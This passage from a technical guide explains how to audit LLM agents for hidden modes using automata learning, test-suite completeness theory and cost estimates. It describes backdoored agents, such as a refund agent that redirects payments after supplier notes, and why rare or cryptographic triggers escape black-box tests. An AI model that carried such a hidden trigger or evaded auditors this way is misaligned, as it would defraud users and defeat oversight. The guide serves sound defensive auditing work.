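Without a counterexample, the learner would have stopped after finding two of the refund agent's six states. No real agent can answer an equivalence query, so the auditor must search for counterexamples by running more tests. An exhaustive test suite can provide a guarantee for small targets, but most searches rely on sampling or guesswork.

### Random sampling

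Random tests can replace the equivalence query if the auditor accepts a small error, as Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed. The auditor first fixes a way of drawing sequences, such as 50 inputs chosen uniformly from the alphabet. Two numbers then set the standard: ε is the largest acceptable share of drawn sequences on which the model is wrong, and δ is the acceptable chance of approving a model that is worse than that. The number of tests follows in three steps:

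1. Suppose the hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of drawn sequences. The chance that q independent draws all miss the error is at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq).
2. The learner usually proposes several hypotheses, and each check is another chance to approve a bad one. The auditor therefore allows a failure probability of δ/2 for the first check, δ/4 for the second and δ/2^i for the i-th. Together these never exceed δ.
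3. Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ/2^i and solving for q gives the size of the i-th check:

q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first check requires about 3,690 sequences, and each later check requires about 690 more than the one before. A check stops early if it finds a counterexample.

The auditor can then be 95% confident that the approved model is right on at least 99.9% of sequences drawn in the same way. The model can still be wrong on other sequences. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* adds that the rule also works for targets that no finite machine describes, which may include agents with growing memory. For such targets, the learner might keep finding counterexamples forever, so it needs a limit on the number of rounds. If it stops only because it reached the limit, its last model has no guarantee.

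Queries that the learner chose don't count toward the 3,690, because the bound requires a fixed sampler that works independently of the learner. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (Da Silva and Yovine, 2026) explains this requirement and applies Angluin's rule to transformers, the kind of neural network behind LLMs.

Their experiments also revealed behavior that an earlier method would have missed however much it sampled. That method, which learns bracket languages, assumed that the target rejects every sequence with unbalanced brackets, and never ran those sequences. For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, it produced a two-state model. When da Silva and Yovine ran the unbalanced sequences too, the transformer accepted some of them, and the model grew to as many as 53 states. If an agent's mapper blocks requests that seem pointless, the learner will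 likewise miss any unexpected responses to them.

### Why a hidden trigger can escape

Suppose the alphabet has ten symbols and a particular sequence of five triggers a hidden mode. Vaandrager and Melse credit Moore with the standard example of such a target, a combination lock. A random five-symbol attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering the mode, so a 95% chance of finding it takes about 300,000 attempts. A model without the hidden mode is wrong on only 0.001% of these attempts, far below the 0.1% that the auditor agreed to accept. The guarantee can therefore hold for a model that lacks the mode. Setting ε just below 0.00001 would cover this trigger, but the first check would then take about 370,000 sequences, and each further symbol in the trigger would multiply that number by ten.

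Longer tests help because each contains many attempts to trigger the mode. The table gives calculated figures for tests of 50 random inputs followed by a request that exposes the mode, such as a payment. These figures apply to modes that stay on once triggered.

| What sets off the mode | Chance that one test does | Tests for a 95% chance | Chance that 3,690 tests all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five particular symbols in a row | 0.046% | about 6,500 | 18% |
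| Six in a row | 0.0045% | about 67,000 | 85% |
| Five in order, with others allowed in between | 57% | 4 | practically 0 |
| Ninth turn onward | 100% | 1 | 0 |

An ordered trigger is hard to hit mainly when a wrong input cancels earlier progress. If the agent remembers each cue until the next one arrives, a few long random conversations will probably set it off.

Any test that runs long enough will reach a behavior triggered by the turn number, but many test generators produce mostly short ones. If a generator ends each test with probability one half after every input, only one test in 256 reaches the ninth turn. If the stopping probability is lowered so that tests average 11 inputs, 47% reach it.

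The auditor can also draw sequences from real customer conversations to estimate how often ordinary customers would encounter behavior that the model gets wrong. This is useful for accidental triggers such as the fishing cue, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who already knows the trigger and can use it deliberately.

### Start from known states

A better-aimed test usually starts with inputs that take the target to a known state, continues with random inputs, and ends with inputs that produce different responses in different states. For the payment agent, the final input would be a payment request.

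Starting from known states saves the most work when the mode lies behind a long routine procedure. If a customer has to complete six steps in order before the agent will pay anything, a random test over ten symbols starts with those six steps once in a million tries on average, while a test that starts from the state after the sixth step doesn't have to guess them. Starting from known states helps much less with a silent trigger, because the agent still replies as usual after the first cue and the learner has no separate state to start from.

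Maehren and colleagues first gave the learner complete normal handshakes as counterexamples, so that it would find the common states early. Transcripts of routine jobs could do the same for an agent. The team chose 42,000 random walks per state after a pilot on 100 popular websites. The pilot used 60,000 walks per state, and 95% of its equivalence tests needed fewer than 42,000 to find their counterexamples. That percentage covers only the counterexamples the pilot found, so the number it missed is unknown.

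Running so many tests was feasible only because the learner could answer 99.8% of its queries, on average, from stored replies. A wrong TLS message normally ends the session, which makes the rest of the sequence predictable, but an agent can carry on after an odd request, so nearly every walk would require a real conversation. At 42,000 walks per state, the refund agent's six-state model would need 252,000 walks.

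### Favor tests that have worked

Many inputs do nothing in most states, and tests that include them are often wasted. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) illustrates this with a drinks machine that never dispenses tea. In one of the learner's hypotheses, the tea and espresso buttons have no effect in any state. Leaving both out of the random middle of each test cuts the suite from 112 tests to 12, which still include a counterexample to the hypothesis.

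For the payment agent, that shortcut would drop the input that matters, because looking up a supplier also seems to have no effect until the learner discovers the hidden mode. Kruger and colleagues guard against such mistakes by mixing several generators, one of which uses the full alphabet. When a generator finds a counterexample, the program raises that generator's weight and uses it more often. One choice in five ignores the weights, so every generator stays in use.

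They tested the mixture on 23 industrial models with 25 to 289 states, with a limit of 100 million input symbols per run. The mixture learned 12 of the models in at least 80% of runs, compared with 3 for the standard randomized tests. On smaller protocol models it was only slightly better. It takes time to identify which generator works, and if an agent's model is small, learning may end before then. Past success also may not predict which generator will find a hidden mode, because the first counterexample from that mode may look nothing like the earlier ones.

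### Mutate the model or the tests

The auditor can also make many copies of the hypothesis, each with a small deliberate error. One copy of the payment agent's model might enter a new state after two notes. A program then generates many random tests and keeps the ones that distinguish the most copies from the original. The auditor runs only those on the agent, so choosing the tests takes computing time but no conversations with the agent. Kruger and colleagues describe this kind of mutation testing as effective for models with fewer than 100 states but as requiring too much computation for large ones. Most agent models should be small enough. The auditor still has to think of the right errors, because if the copies only change after one note, the selection won't favor tests with two.

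A fuzzer instead creates tests by slightly changing earlier input sequences. It runs each new sequence and, if the sequence reaches code that no earlier test reached, keeps it for further changes. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues, 2016) compared a fuzzer with a TTT learner that used random conformance tests. Across nine programs, the fuzzer found 271 error states, including 21 that the learner missed. The learner found 252, including 2 that the fuzzer missed.

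In a separate experiment, they gave the fuzzer's sequences to the learner as possible counterexamples. The biggest improvement was on a program with 23 known error states:

| Source of counterexamples | States learned | Errors found | Learning time | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic test suite (W-method) | 21 | 1 | 4 hours | 52 million |
| Fuzzer | 7,402 | 21 | 16 minutes, after a day of fuzzing | 459,000 |

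Smetsers and colleagues compiled the programs to report which code each test ran, which gave the fuzzer information that an agent auditor may lack. An auditor with access to the harness could do the same for the harness's control code. This wouldn't help find a trigger in the model's weights, because a language model runs essentially the same code for every input.

### Use rules and suspected triggers

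The auditor may know of things the agent must never do, such as pay an account that isn't on the invoice. *Black-box checking* tests every hypothesis, including the early ones, against these rules. If a hypothesis predicts a violation, the auditor runs that sequence on the agent. Either the agent breaks the rule, or its reply contradicts the hypothesis and becomes a counterexample.

*Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this on 77 simulated targets based on models of real protocol software and controllers. Where the learner could recover the whole model, black-box checking found violations with 3% of the queries needed to learn the model first and then check the rules. On a difficult industrial set, it found 96% of the violations, even though the learner couldn't always finish the model. It was also far better at finding deep bugs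 than tests generated from the rules alone.

Pellen and colleagues also checked every reply against the rules as it arrived. An agent auditor should do the same, because this would catch a single redirected payment before a majority vote discarded it. Predicted violations are less useful for finding a silent trigger, since a hypothesis that lacks the hidden mode may not predict any.

The auditor could give an LLM the alphabet, the current model and a list of suspected triggers, and ask it for sequences that set up each trigger and end with a request that would expose the mode. Ordinary code should then remove duplicates and sequences the learner has already run, because the agents that Menaged and colleagues tested often repeated themselves.

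None of these experiments measures how well LLM suggestions find hidden modes in agents, but random search is a weak baseline. For the five-symbol trigger, 1,000 random attempts have a 1% chance of success, so 1,000 LLM suggestions would do better if they were more than 1% likely to include the right sequence. That seems plausible for a trigger modeled on a published attack, or for cues that belong together, such as a change of auditor followed by a change of bank. An LLM has no obvious advantage in finding an arbitrary series of ordinary requests, so the auditor should keep some of the budget for random tests.

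### When to stop and what to report

Smetsers and colleagues judged their models partly by how long the search had gone without finding new behavior. For ten programs, the learner produced its last hypothesis within about a day, and another week of testing found no counterexample. The researchers were confident in those models, though not certain. For the other eight, the learner was still finding new states every ten minutes after a week, so they knew those models were incomplete.

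An agent auditor will rarely have a spare week of testing, and it is tempting to stop when the results look good. It is better to fix the rule before the audit starts, for example:

1. Run every sequence on the list of suspected triggers, with enough repetitions to catch the rarest behavior that the audit is meant to find.
2. Run a set number of random walks from each state of the hypothesis.
3. Draw q_i new sequences from the fixed distribution.

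If any step produces a counterexample that holds up when repeated, the learner builds a new hypothesis and the auditor returns to step 1. The auditor can check the new hypothesis against stored replies without querying the agent again, but step 3 always needs new draws because the learner has already fitted its hypothesis to the old ones. The search is complete when one hypothesis passes all three steps. If the money runs out first, the auditor should report the search as unfinished.

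The auditor should publish the alphabet, the sampling distribution, ε and δ, the longest test, the number of walks per state and the list of suspected triggers. It also helps to name a trigger the search would probably have missed. Suppose the ten-symbol agent's first hypothesis passes all 3,690 random tests of 50 inputs. The auditor could write that, with 95% confidence, the hypothesis is wrong on at most 0.1% of such tests, and that the tests had an 85% chance of missing a mode that starts after six particular inputs in a row.

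## What a completed test suite guarantees

Even if the target passes every test in a planned suite, it may behave differently on sequences longer than the longest test. The models that Lu and colleagues trained, for example, start to behave differently at the ninth turn. A longer suite would still leave sequences beyond its own longest test unchecked.

To get a guarantee, the tester has to rule out some machines in advance. The machines that the tester still considers possible form the fault domain. A suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes all the tests also matches the hypothesis on every input sequence. The usual fault domain contains all machines with at most k more states than the hypothesis, and a suite that is complete for this domain is called k-complete. The tester chooses k, and no test result can confirm that k is large enough.

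### The W-method

Vasilevskii and Chow independently worked out the standard way to build a k-complete suite in the 1970s. Each test has three parts:

1. Reach a known state, using one fixed access sequence for each state of the hypothesis.
2. Run a sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs. The suite contains every such sequence.
3. Identify the state reached, by running sequences that produce different replies from different states. The set of these sequences is the characterization set, W, which gives the method its name.

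The refund agent's first hypothesis had two states, unverified and verified. Its access sequences were the empty sequence and v (valid identity details), and one refund request, r, was enough to tell the states apart. If x is a supplier note and k = 0, the suite is r r, v r, x r, v r r, v v r and v x r.

The k + 1 in the middle comes from a counting argument. Suppose the target has at most k more states than the hypothesis. The identifying sequences first confirm that the access sequences reach different states, as the hypothesis predicts. That leaves at most k other states. A shortest route from the known states to any of these never visits the same state twice, so it takes at most k inputs. One more input tries each transition out of that state, and the identifying sequences check where the transition leads.

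If the hypothesis has n states and the alphabet has |I| input symbols, there are n access sequences, |I|^(k+1) middle parts of the full length and at most n − 1 identifying sequences. That makes about n²·|I|^(k+1) tests. For a model with 10 states and 10 input symbols, the calculation gives:

| Extra states allowed (k) | Largest target covered | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 states | 1,000 |
| 1 | 11 states | 10,000 |
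| 2 | 12 states | 100,000 |
| 3 | 13 states | 1,000,000 |

A model that needs only one identifying sequence, such as the two-state refund model, would need about a tenth as many tests. Each extra state would still multiply the number of tests by ten.

### Why the exponent can't be avoided

Moore's combination lock shows that this growth comes from the problem, not from the W-method. The target has ten input symbols and appears to have one state, but it also has k hidden states that record progress through a secret code of k + 1 symbols. A wrong symbol cancels the progress, and every reply looks normal until the last correct symbol arrives.

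If a suite omits one of the 10^(k+1) possible codes, a lock with that code passes every test, so a complete suite must try every code. One long test can try many codes, but each input completes at most one, so the suite needs at least 10^(k+1) inputs, or a million for k = 5. Choosing each test based on earlier replies doesn't help, because all wrong codes produce the same replies.

A small k is also hard to justify. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) say that assuming a limit on the number of states is typically unrealistic, and argue that testers should aim to find bugs quickly instead of trying to show that a model is correct.

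An agent with ten known states that also remembers whether it has read a certain note may have 20 states. To cover them all by counting, the auditor would need k = 10, for which the formula gives ten trillion tests.

### Measuring distance instead of counting states

In 1964 Hennie asked for practical tests that would still work when the number of states "may increase appreciably". In response, Vaandrager and Melse proposed a different fault domain. It contains every machine whose states can all be reached by a sequence from A, the set of access sequences, followed by at most k inputs. They call a suite k-A-complete if it is complete for this domain and also catches any machine in which two sequences from A lead to equivalent states. If A has one sequence for each state of the hypothesis, a k-A-complete suite is also k-complete.

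The new domain can be far larger. For a model of a TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 gives a domain that includes machines with up to 9,309 states, whereas the state-counting guarantee only covers machines with up to 57. The tester doesn't have to run any additional tests to get this stronger guarantee. Vaandrager and Melse proved that suites from several existing methods, including the W-method, already provide it.

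Suppose the agent that remembers a note can read it in any of its ten known states, and reading it changes nothing else. Each of the ten extra states is then one input away from a known state, so a suite for k = 1 covers this agent with about 10,000 tests instead of ten trillion.

Their proof covers two families of methods:

- The Wp-method uses the full characterization set after the shorter middle parts. After the longest ones, it runs only the sequences needed to identify the state that the hypothesis predicts. The W-method is a special case.
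- The HSI-method gives every state its own identifying sequences throughout. For any two states, the two sets must share a sequence that tells those states apart.

Three other well-known methods, H, SPY and SPYH, produce k-complete suites that are not always k-A-complete. For the turnstile with one extra state, SPYH produces five tests, and the W-method produces six after tests contained in longer ones are removed. SPYH uses one fewer test because it runs "coin, push, coin, push" after an initial push instead of from the start, which is reasonable if pushing a locked bar changes nothing. Vaandrager and Melse describe a faulty turnstile that passes all five SPYH tests, even though it has only five states, each within one input of a known state. The W-method's suite would expose the fault because it runs "coin, push, coin, push" from the start.

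An auditor should therefore check which method a testing tool uses before claiming the stronger guarantee. For an agent, I would use W, Wp or HSI and give up the small saving that other methods offer.

### The refund agent's suites

The refund agent has six states, four more than the first hypothesis. The extra states correspond to one or two notes, before or after the identity details, so each is within two inputs of a known state. The table gives calculated figures for suites based on the two-state hypothesis. It counts only the tests with the longest middle part, because they contain all the shorter ones.

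| k | Tests | Largest target covered by counting states | Largest target covered by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 states | 2 states |
| 1 | 18 | 3 states | 7 states |
| 2 | 54 | 4 states | 22 states |

(A few tests are the beginnings of others, so the auditor actually has to run 5, 15 and 45.)

To guarantee that the two-state model fails, the auditor would need k = 4 and 486 tests when choosing k by counting states, but only k = 2 and 54 tests when choosing it by distance. The suite for k = 1 already exposes the hidden mode, because it contains v x x r, on which the agent pays another account.

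After the learner uses the counterexamples to build the six-state model, the auditor needs a new suite, because the old one guarantees nothing about the new hypothesis. The sequence r v r x r distinguishes all six states. The first refund request shows whether the agent has verified the customer, and the next two show how many notes it has read. Using this sequence, a suite for k = 2 has 175 different tests of at most 11 inputs and covers targets with up to 58 states. Checking the model takes more work than learning it, since L\* needed at most 96 different queries to learn the same machine.

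Distance helps much less when the hidden states form a line. With the ninth-turn trigger, the last hidden state is eight inputs from the start, so with a ten-symbol alphabet a complete suite would need a billion tests to cover what any single nine-turn conversation exposes. A complete suite is good at finding short, specific combinations of inputs, so the auditor should also run some very long tests.

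### Smaller suites from stronger assumptions

Testers can also shrink a suite by making assumptions that rule out more machines. Kruger and colleagues prove that if errors are assumed to persist until the next reset, a tester can end each test after its first predicted error and keep the guarantee for all targets that fit the assumption. In a simplified TLS example, this cuts the total length of seven tests from 18 inputs to 11. If the tester also knows exactly which sequences avoid errors, only a single test of two inputs remains.

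The same reasoning applies to an agent when the auditor can check the assumptions in the harness. If the code closes the session after three failed identity checks and ignores all later messages, tests that continue past that point add nothing. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, so the audit report should state it.

### Targets outside the fault domain

A suite can still be useful when the assumption isn't met. Hübner, Huang and Peleska (2015), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Novel Equivalence Class Partition Testing Strategy*, tested this on a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. They made many faulty versions of each and compared three test methods: random inputs, a complete suite that divides inputs into classes and always uses the same value from each class, and the same suite with values drawn at random from each class. The complete suite found significantly more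 faults than random inputs did, and the version with random values found the most.

This is encouraging for accidental faults but less informative about hidden modes, because the researchers produced the faulty versions by systematically changing controllers, and nobody had designed them to evade tests. Vaandrager and Melse also leave open how often real faulty systems fall inside their larger domain for a small k, and suggest repeating this experiment to find out. There appears to be no comparable evidence for LLM agents.

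The experiment suggests how an auditor might use a fixed number of tests. Faults can be confined to a narrow range of values within one class, which Hübner and colleagues call a trapdoor. Dividing the classes more finely can expose narrower trapdoors, but it enlarges the alphabet, and when k = 2, doubling the alphabet multiplies the number of tests by eight. Hübner and colleagues recommend keeping classes based on the model's conditions and boundary values, then drawing more random values from each. For the refund agent, that would mean trying many different notes for x before splitting x into several symbols.

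### What randomness does to the guarantee

All of these proofs assume that the target always gives the same replies to the same inputs. If the refund agent redirects only half its payments in the hidden mode, one run of v x x r has a 50% chance of passing. The suite still contains the test that can expose the hidden mode, but passing it once no longer proves that the mode is absent.

Repeating the tests makes the guarantee probabilistic. If the auditor runs every test 29 times and keeps the minority replies, the suite has at least a 95% chance of catching a wrong behavior that appears in at least 10% of runs of one of its tests.

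Theorists have begun to extend complete suites beyond deterministic machines. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, generalize the W-method to non-deterministic automata, which can have several possible next states for the same input, and to weighted automata, which attach numbers to their transitions. In one family of examples, the non-deterministic machine has n + 2 states and an equivalent deterministic machine needs 2^(n+1). Their suite grows with the square of n, whereas the ordinary W-method's suite grows exponentially. (The two suites cover different fault domains, so the shorter one isn't simply a better version of the other.)

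The non-deterministic automata that Kocsis and colleagues study accept a sequence if at least one possible run accepts it, so the answer to each test is fixed, unlike the answers of a random agent. The framework also applies formally to probabilistic automata, but each test then has to return the exact probability of each output. A tester can only estimate these probabilities from samples, and Kocsis and colleagues say that such models need further analysis. Their extension doesn't yet include the Wp and HSI methods, which usually need fewer tests.

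For now, an auditor can claim completeness only for a deterministic abstraction of the agent, such as its most common reply to each sequence. Even that claim holds only if a small state machine can describe those replies.

### What abstract symbols do to the guarantee

A complete suite for r, v and x covers every sequence of those symbols, but the agent receives actual messages. If the mapper always sends the same note for x, the guarantee applies to that note. It extends to other notes only if they have the same effect as that one in every state.

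For structured data, Huang and Peleska's representative inputs can justify this step. Each representative becomes a symbol in the alphabet I, so the number of representatives matters. In their example with six conditions and five output rules, the general upper bound is 210 representatives, but four are enough. With k = 1, the factor |I|^(k+1) is 44,100 for 210 symbols and 16 for four.

Nobody has a comparable list of conditions for the meanings of supplier notes, so the completeness theorem doesn't cover notes the mapper never sent. If two notes grouped under the symbol x turn out to have different effects, the agent lies outside every fault domain discussed here, and the auditor has to split x and run a new suite before claiming completeness.

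### Triggers that queries can't find

A larger budget can overcome only some of these limits. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers a trigger set with no pattern that a tester could exploit, where each input has probability ε of being a trigger. Even if the tester uses earlier replies to choose each query, m queries have at most an mε chance of hitting a trigger. If ε is one in a million, 10,000 queries have at most a 1% chance.

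This is a worst case, and most published triggers are easier to find. A person might guess a fishing cue or a change of auditor. Scattering triggers at random also has a drawback for the attacker, because it makes them as rare in use as in testing. To make a trigger easy to use but practically impossible for the tester to find, the attacker needs information that the tester lacks, such as a cryptographic key.

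*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no polynomial-time tester limited to querying the classifier can detect. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and their existence is a standard assumption in cryptography.

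The attacker does need the right kind of access. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Installing such a backdoor amounts to learning its trigger rule from examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule in the same way. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed through poisoned labels.

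That result is reassuring about poisoned data, but it is of little direct help to a black-box auditor. The defender in the proof has the model's weights and labeled examples of the trigger, while the auditor is still looking for a first example. Kaneko also excludes backdoors written directly into the weights and backdoors that rely on an outside program to check the trigger. If an agent's harness contains such a check, reading the code would be a far better way to find it than sending more queries.

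A completed test suite doesn't rule out a key-based backdoor. If the mapper never produces a message with a valid key, the agent can match the learned machine on every sequence of the mapper's messages and still contain the backdoor.

### A statement the auditor can sign

Suppose the auditor runs each of the 175 tests for the six-state refund model 29 times, which makes 5,075 runs, and every reply matches. The following sentence would be true:

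The refund agent replied as the six-state model predicts in all 29 runs of each of the 175 tests. Every run followed a full reset and used only the saved messages for r, v and x. The model is therefore correct for every sequence of these messages if the agent's replies to them are deterministic and each of its states can be reached by one of the six listed access sequences followed by at most two inputs. The tests do not establish how the agent responds to any other message.

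## Costs and the ways learning fails to finish

The cost of running a test suite is a product of four numbers:

cost = tests × repetitions × turns per test × price per turn

Suppose an agent's model has 20 states and 10 input symbols. A complete suite that allows for one extra state has about 20² × 10², or 40,000, tests. If the auditor runs each test seven times, with six turns per test at one cent per turn, the suite costs 40,000 × 7 × 6 × $0.01 = $16,800. Allowing for two extra states raises the cost to $168,000, and allowing for three raises it to $1.68 million.

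The price of one cent is an assumption. A cent buys 5,000 tokens at $2 per million but only 500 at $20 per million, so the auditor should redo the calculation with the provider's current rates and token counts from a few trial conversations. Long tests also cost more per turn, because the model normally reprocesses the whole conversation each time. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 21,000 tokens in a six-turn test and about 1.3 million in a 50-turn test, so the average turn in the longer test uses about seven times as many tokens.

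Seven repetitions are too few to catch rare behavior reliably. A behavior that appears 10% of the time requires 29, which raises the cost of the suite to $69,600, and one that appears 1% of the time requires 299, which raises it to about $718,000. Even with seven repetitions, the $16,800 suite would take 97 days at five seconds per turn if the tests ran one after another. A hundred copies of the agent could finish it in about a day, provided that each had its own memory, files and test accounts.

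Small audits are much cheaper. The refund agent's 175 tests have at most 11 turns each, so running each test 29 times would cost no more than $560 at the assumed price. But the formula covers only one hypothesis, and the learner may go through many. For the median server that Maehren and colleagues learned, the learner proposed 31 hypotheses with the first alphabet and 264 with the second. Most of these cost less to test than a full suite would, since testing stops at the first counterexample.

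### Models that keep growing

Adding symbols raises the cost fairly predictably. When the suite allows for one extra state, going from 10 symbols to 20 quadruples the number of tests and raises the cost of the $16,800 suite to $67,200. The increase was steeper on live TLS servers, where the median number of queries that reached the server rose from 1,760 with an alphabet of up to 9 symbols to 48,048 with one of up to 20. Maehren and colleagues paused for at least 1.5 seconds after each connection, so the pauses alone took about 20 hours for the larger alphabet.

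If the query count jumps like this between stages, the auditor can add fewer symbols at a time or group related ones. Kruger and colleagues describe an earlier project on a printer's control software that used such groups to generate more effective tests. For an agent, one group might contain payment symbols and another calendar symbols. Some tests should still mix the groups, because a date could trigger a redirected payment.

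A model can also grow without limit when the alphabet is small and fixed. When de Ruiter and Poll first tried to learn OpenSSL, the server stored any heartbeat messages that arrived during the handshake and answered them only after the handshake had finished. A server with three stored heartbeats behaves differently from one with two, so each additional heartbeat creates a new state, and no finite state machine can represent them all. They had to remove the heartbeat from OpenSSL's alphabet.

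An agent that quotes earlier turns has the same problem. If it ends every reply with a list of the payments so far, and the mapper records the list, then every payment history is a separate state. The auditor will see a chain of new states, each with one more item in its output than the last, and the counterexamples will keep getting longer.

Removing the input stops the growth but can hide a fault. The heartbeat message exposed the shadow path in GnuTLS, and a model of OpenSSL learned without it could not show a similar flaw. Simplifying the output is usually better. If the mapper had reported "one or more saved answers" without counting them, the heartbeats would not have created an endless chain. For the agent, ordinary code can check the list against the payments actually made and report only whether it is correct. Maehren and colleagues kept the heartbeat but added it last, to their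 largest alphabet, because they knew it produced many obscure states in some versions of OpenSSL.

Remembered sessions enlarge the model in a more limited way. A TLS server that can resume a session needs two copies of most of its states. Maehren and colleagues concluded that including resumption made learning significantly slower, and that a Mealy machine represents this kind of memory poorly. The problem could be much worse for an agent with long-term memory. If the agent may or may not have saved each of five independent facts, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which would turn a six-state model into one with 192 states.

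In the diagram, this looks like copies of one pattern that differ only in their response to one or two inputs. The auditor can learn the agent first with an empty memory and then from a few prepared memories, and compare the small machines. Repeated patterns can also come from a bug in the mapper. In the TLS study, 43 machines contained redundant states because the mapper failed to apply its blocking rule when it repeated queries for a vote.

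### Answers that keep changing

Maehren and colleagues failed to finish learning state machines for most of the servers they tried. Of the 5,851 domains that supported TLS, learning finished for 1,285 and stopped during the first two alphabets for 4,527. In that second group, 173 servers had blocked the connections, and the rest exceeded the time limit, which was 24 hours for the first alphabet and 72 for the second. For the other 39 domains, learning completed both alphabets but failed later.

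Conflicting answers were probably a major cause of unfinished runs. Each conflict led to a vote and then a restart, so a server that kept giving conflicting answers could keep the learner restarting until time ran out. Late replies can cause conflicts, and so can a website that spreads its connections over several servers with different software. While the learner was using the first alphabet, the median was 15 conflicts for servers it eventually finished and 86 for those it didn't.

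A high number of conflicts is a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict whether learning will finish. A quarter of the failures had 12 conflicts or fewer, and one success had 2,034. Timing was a better guide in the pilot study, where learning either failed early or got through all the alphabets without trouble. An agent auditor could therefore set a strict spending limit for the first alphabet and, if learning exceeds it, fix the test setup before continuing.

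Maehren and colleagues suggest that future learners could attach a confidence level to each part of the model and stop exploring the parts where answers keep changing, so that one unreliable part doesn't block the whole audit. However, that part might be a hidden mode that appears only some of the time, so the auditor should investigate it separately by comparing how often each reply appears.

Voting doesn't help if the target itself has changed. Suppose the provider updates the model halfway through the audit. Seven new runs of a sequence may all agree, but thousands of stored replies still describe the old model, and the learner builds a machine that mixes the two. A leaky reset can also produce replies that contradict stored ones. Rerunning a conflicting sequence at different times and after different queries should help to identify the cause:

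| Cause | What the new runs are likely to show |
|---|---|
| Randomness in the agent | They disagree with one another, whatever ran before them |
| Leaky reset | The reply depends on which query ran just before |
| Model update | They agree with one another but contradict many replies from before a certain date |

To make this comparison possible, the auditor should store the time, the model version and the preceding query with every reply. After an update, replies from the old version are no longer evidence about the new one, though the auditor can still use the old model to choose which sequences to test. After a leak, the auditor has to repair the reset and discard every reply the leak could have affected, which may be all of them. A 97-day audit is risky partly because the provider may update the model before it ends.

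### Savings that depend on the session ending

Because a TLS server normally closes the connection after an error, de Ruiter and Poll changed the W-method to stop extending a test once the connection closes. For GnuTLS 3.3.12 with their larger alphabet, the number of tests fell from 68,578 to 4,126 and the total time from 4 hours 9 minutes to 27 minutes. Both versions produced models with the same number of states.

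The saving disappears when the target keeps the connection open. RSA BSAFE for C, another TLS library, kept it open at the end of the protocol. Its model had nine states, the same as the Java library's, and the learner made 584 membership queries for each. But checking the BSAFE model took 26,353 tests, compared with 2,458 for the Java library, and the whole process took over eight hours instead of 41 minutes. An agent that answers whatever the user says next is more like BSAFE, because it also keeps the exchange open.

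Caching also depends partly on closed sessions. In the study of live servers, the 99.8% of queries answered from stored replies include those where the cache repeats a reply the server has already given and those where the mapper fills in a reply it can predict, such as one after a closed connection. On OpenSSL 3.4.0 with the first alphabet, Maehren and colleagues found that learning took 140,707 connections and about six hours with an ordinary cache, but 2,447 connections and 15 minutes when the mapper also filled in predictable replies.

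Agent auditors can use the first kind of saving but seldom the second. With the second TLS alphabet, the cache answered a median of 22 million queries, while 48,048 reached the server. At six turns per query and one cent per turn, 22 million queries to an agent would cost $1.3 million, and 48,048 would cost about $2,900. But with an agent whose replies vary randomly, a cache that keeps returning the first reply it stored would hide most rare behavior.

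An auditor who controls the harness can also copy the conversation, memory and files partway through a test, then start several continuations from the copy without rerunning the earlier turns. If six-turn tests share their first four turns, this removes up to two-thirds of the turns. However, the continuations share any random choices the agent made in those four turns, so the auditor should make several copies from separate runs.

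### Using known errors

Kruger and colleagues went further by telling the learner in advance which input sequences lead to errors. The table shows the average number of inputs and resets needed to learn a 14-state model of a GnuTLS 3.3.8 server:

| What the learner knew | Inputs and resets |
|---|---|
| Errors last until the next reset | 185,493 |
| The same, plus cautious rules that the researchers took from the TLS standard | 5,251 |
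| The same, plus exactly which sequences cause errors | 512 |

The gap was even larger for a 115-state model of a component in a chip-making machine. With complete knowledge of the errors, the learner needed 8,368 inputs and resets on average. The standard version of L# had found 27 states when it reached its limit of a million inputs and resets. The simulations stopped as soon as the hypothesis was correct, so these figures exclude the final round of tests that an auditor would have to run.

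Wrong rules can ruin the result. When the researchers deliberately altered correct rules and had the learner trust them, 56% of the learned models were wrong. With rules derived from random logs, 87% were wrong. The learner did not detect the bad rules in either case. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 to write rules from the TLS standard, and these were safe to rely on for only 2 of the 18 TLS models. An auditor who asks a language model to list the requests an agent will always refuse should expect similar mistakes.

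Even a correct list would be risky to use this way, because a user may be able to persuade the agent to do something it first refused. If the mapper ends every test at the first refusal, it will miss any agent that refuses a payment once but makes it when the user insists. Kruger and colleagues leave recoverable errors to future work.

### Learning the parts separately

When a system consists of parts that work side by side, its total number of states can be the product of the numbers in the parts. Ten independent yes-or-no settings give 1,024 combined states, but ten separate machines would need only 20 between them. Henry, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement*, developed a learner that finds the parts by itself, using only the behavior of the whole system:

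1. It gives each symbol its own small machine, as if no symbol affected any other.
2. It combines the machines and checks the result against the whole system.
3. If a counterexample shows that the current division can't explain the replies, it puts the symbols that interact into a shared alphabet and learns those parts again. Otherwise, it corrects the individual machines.

The refund agent would divide into a two-state machine for the identity check and a three-state machine for the number of notes, linked by the replies to refund requests. That is five states instead of six, so the method would hardly be worth using there. But for a simulated system of producers and consumers with 30,344 states, L\* made about 223 million membership queries and the new method made 2,454.

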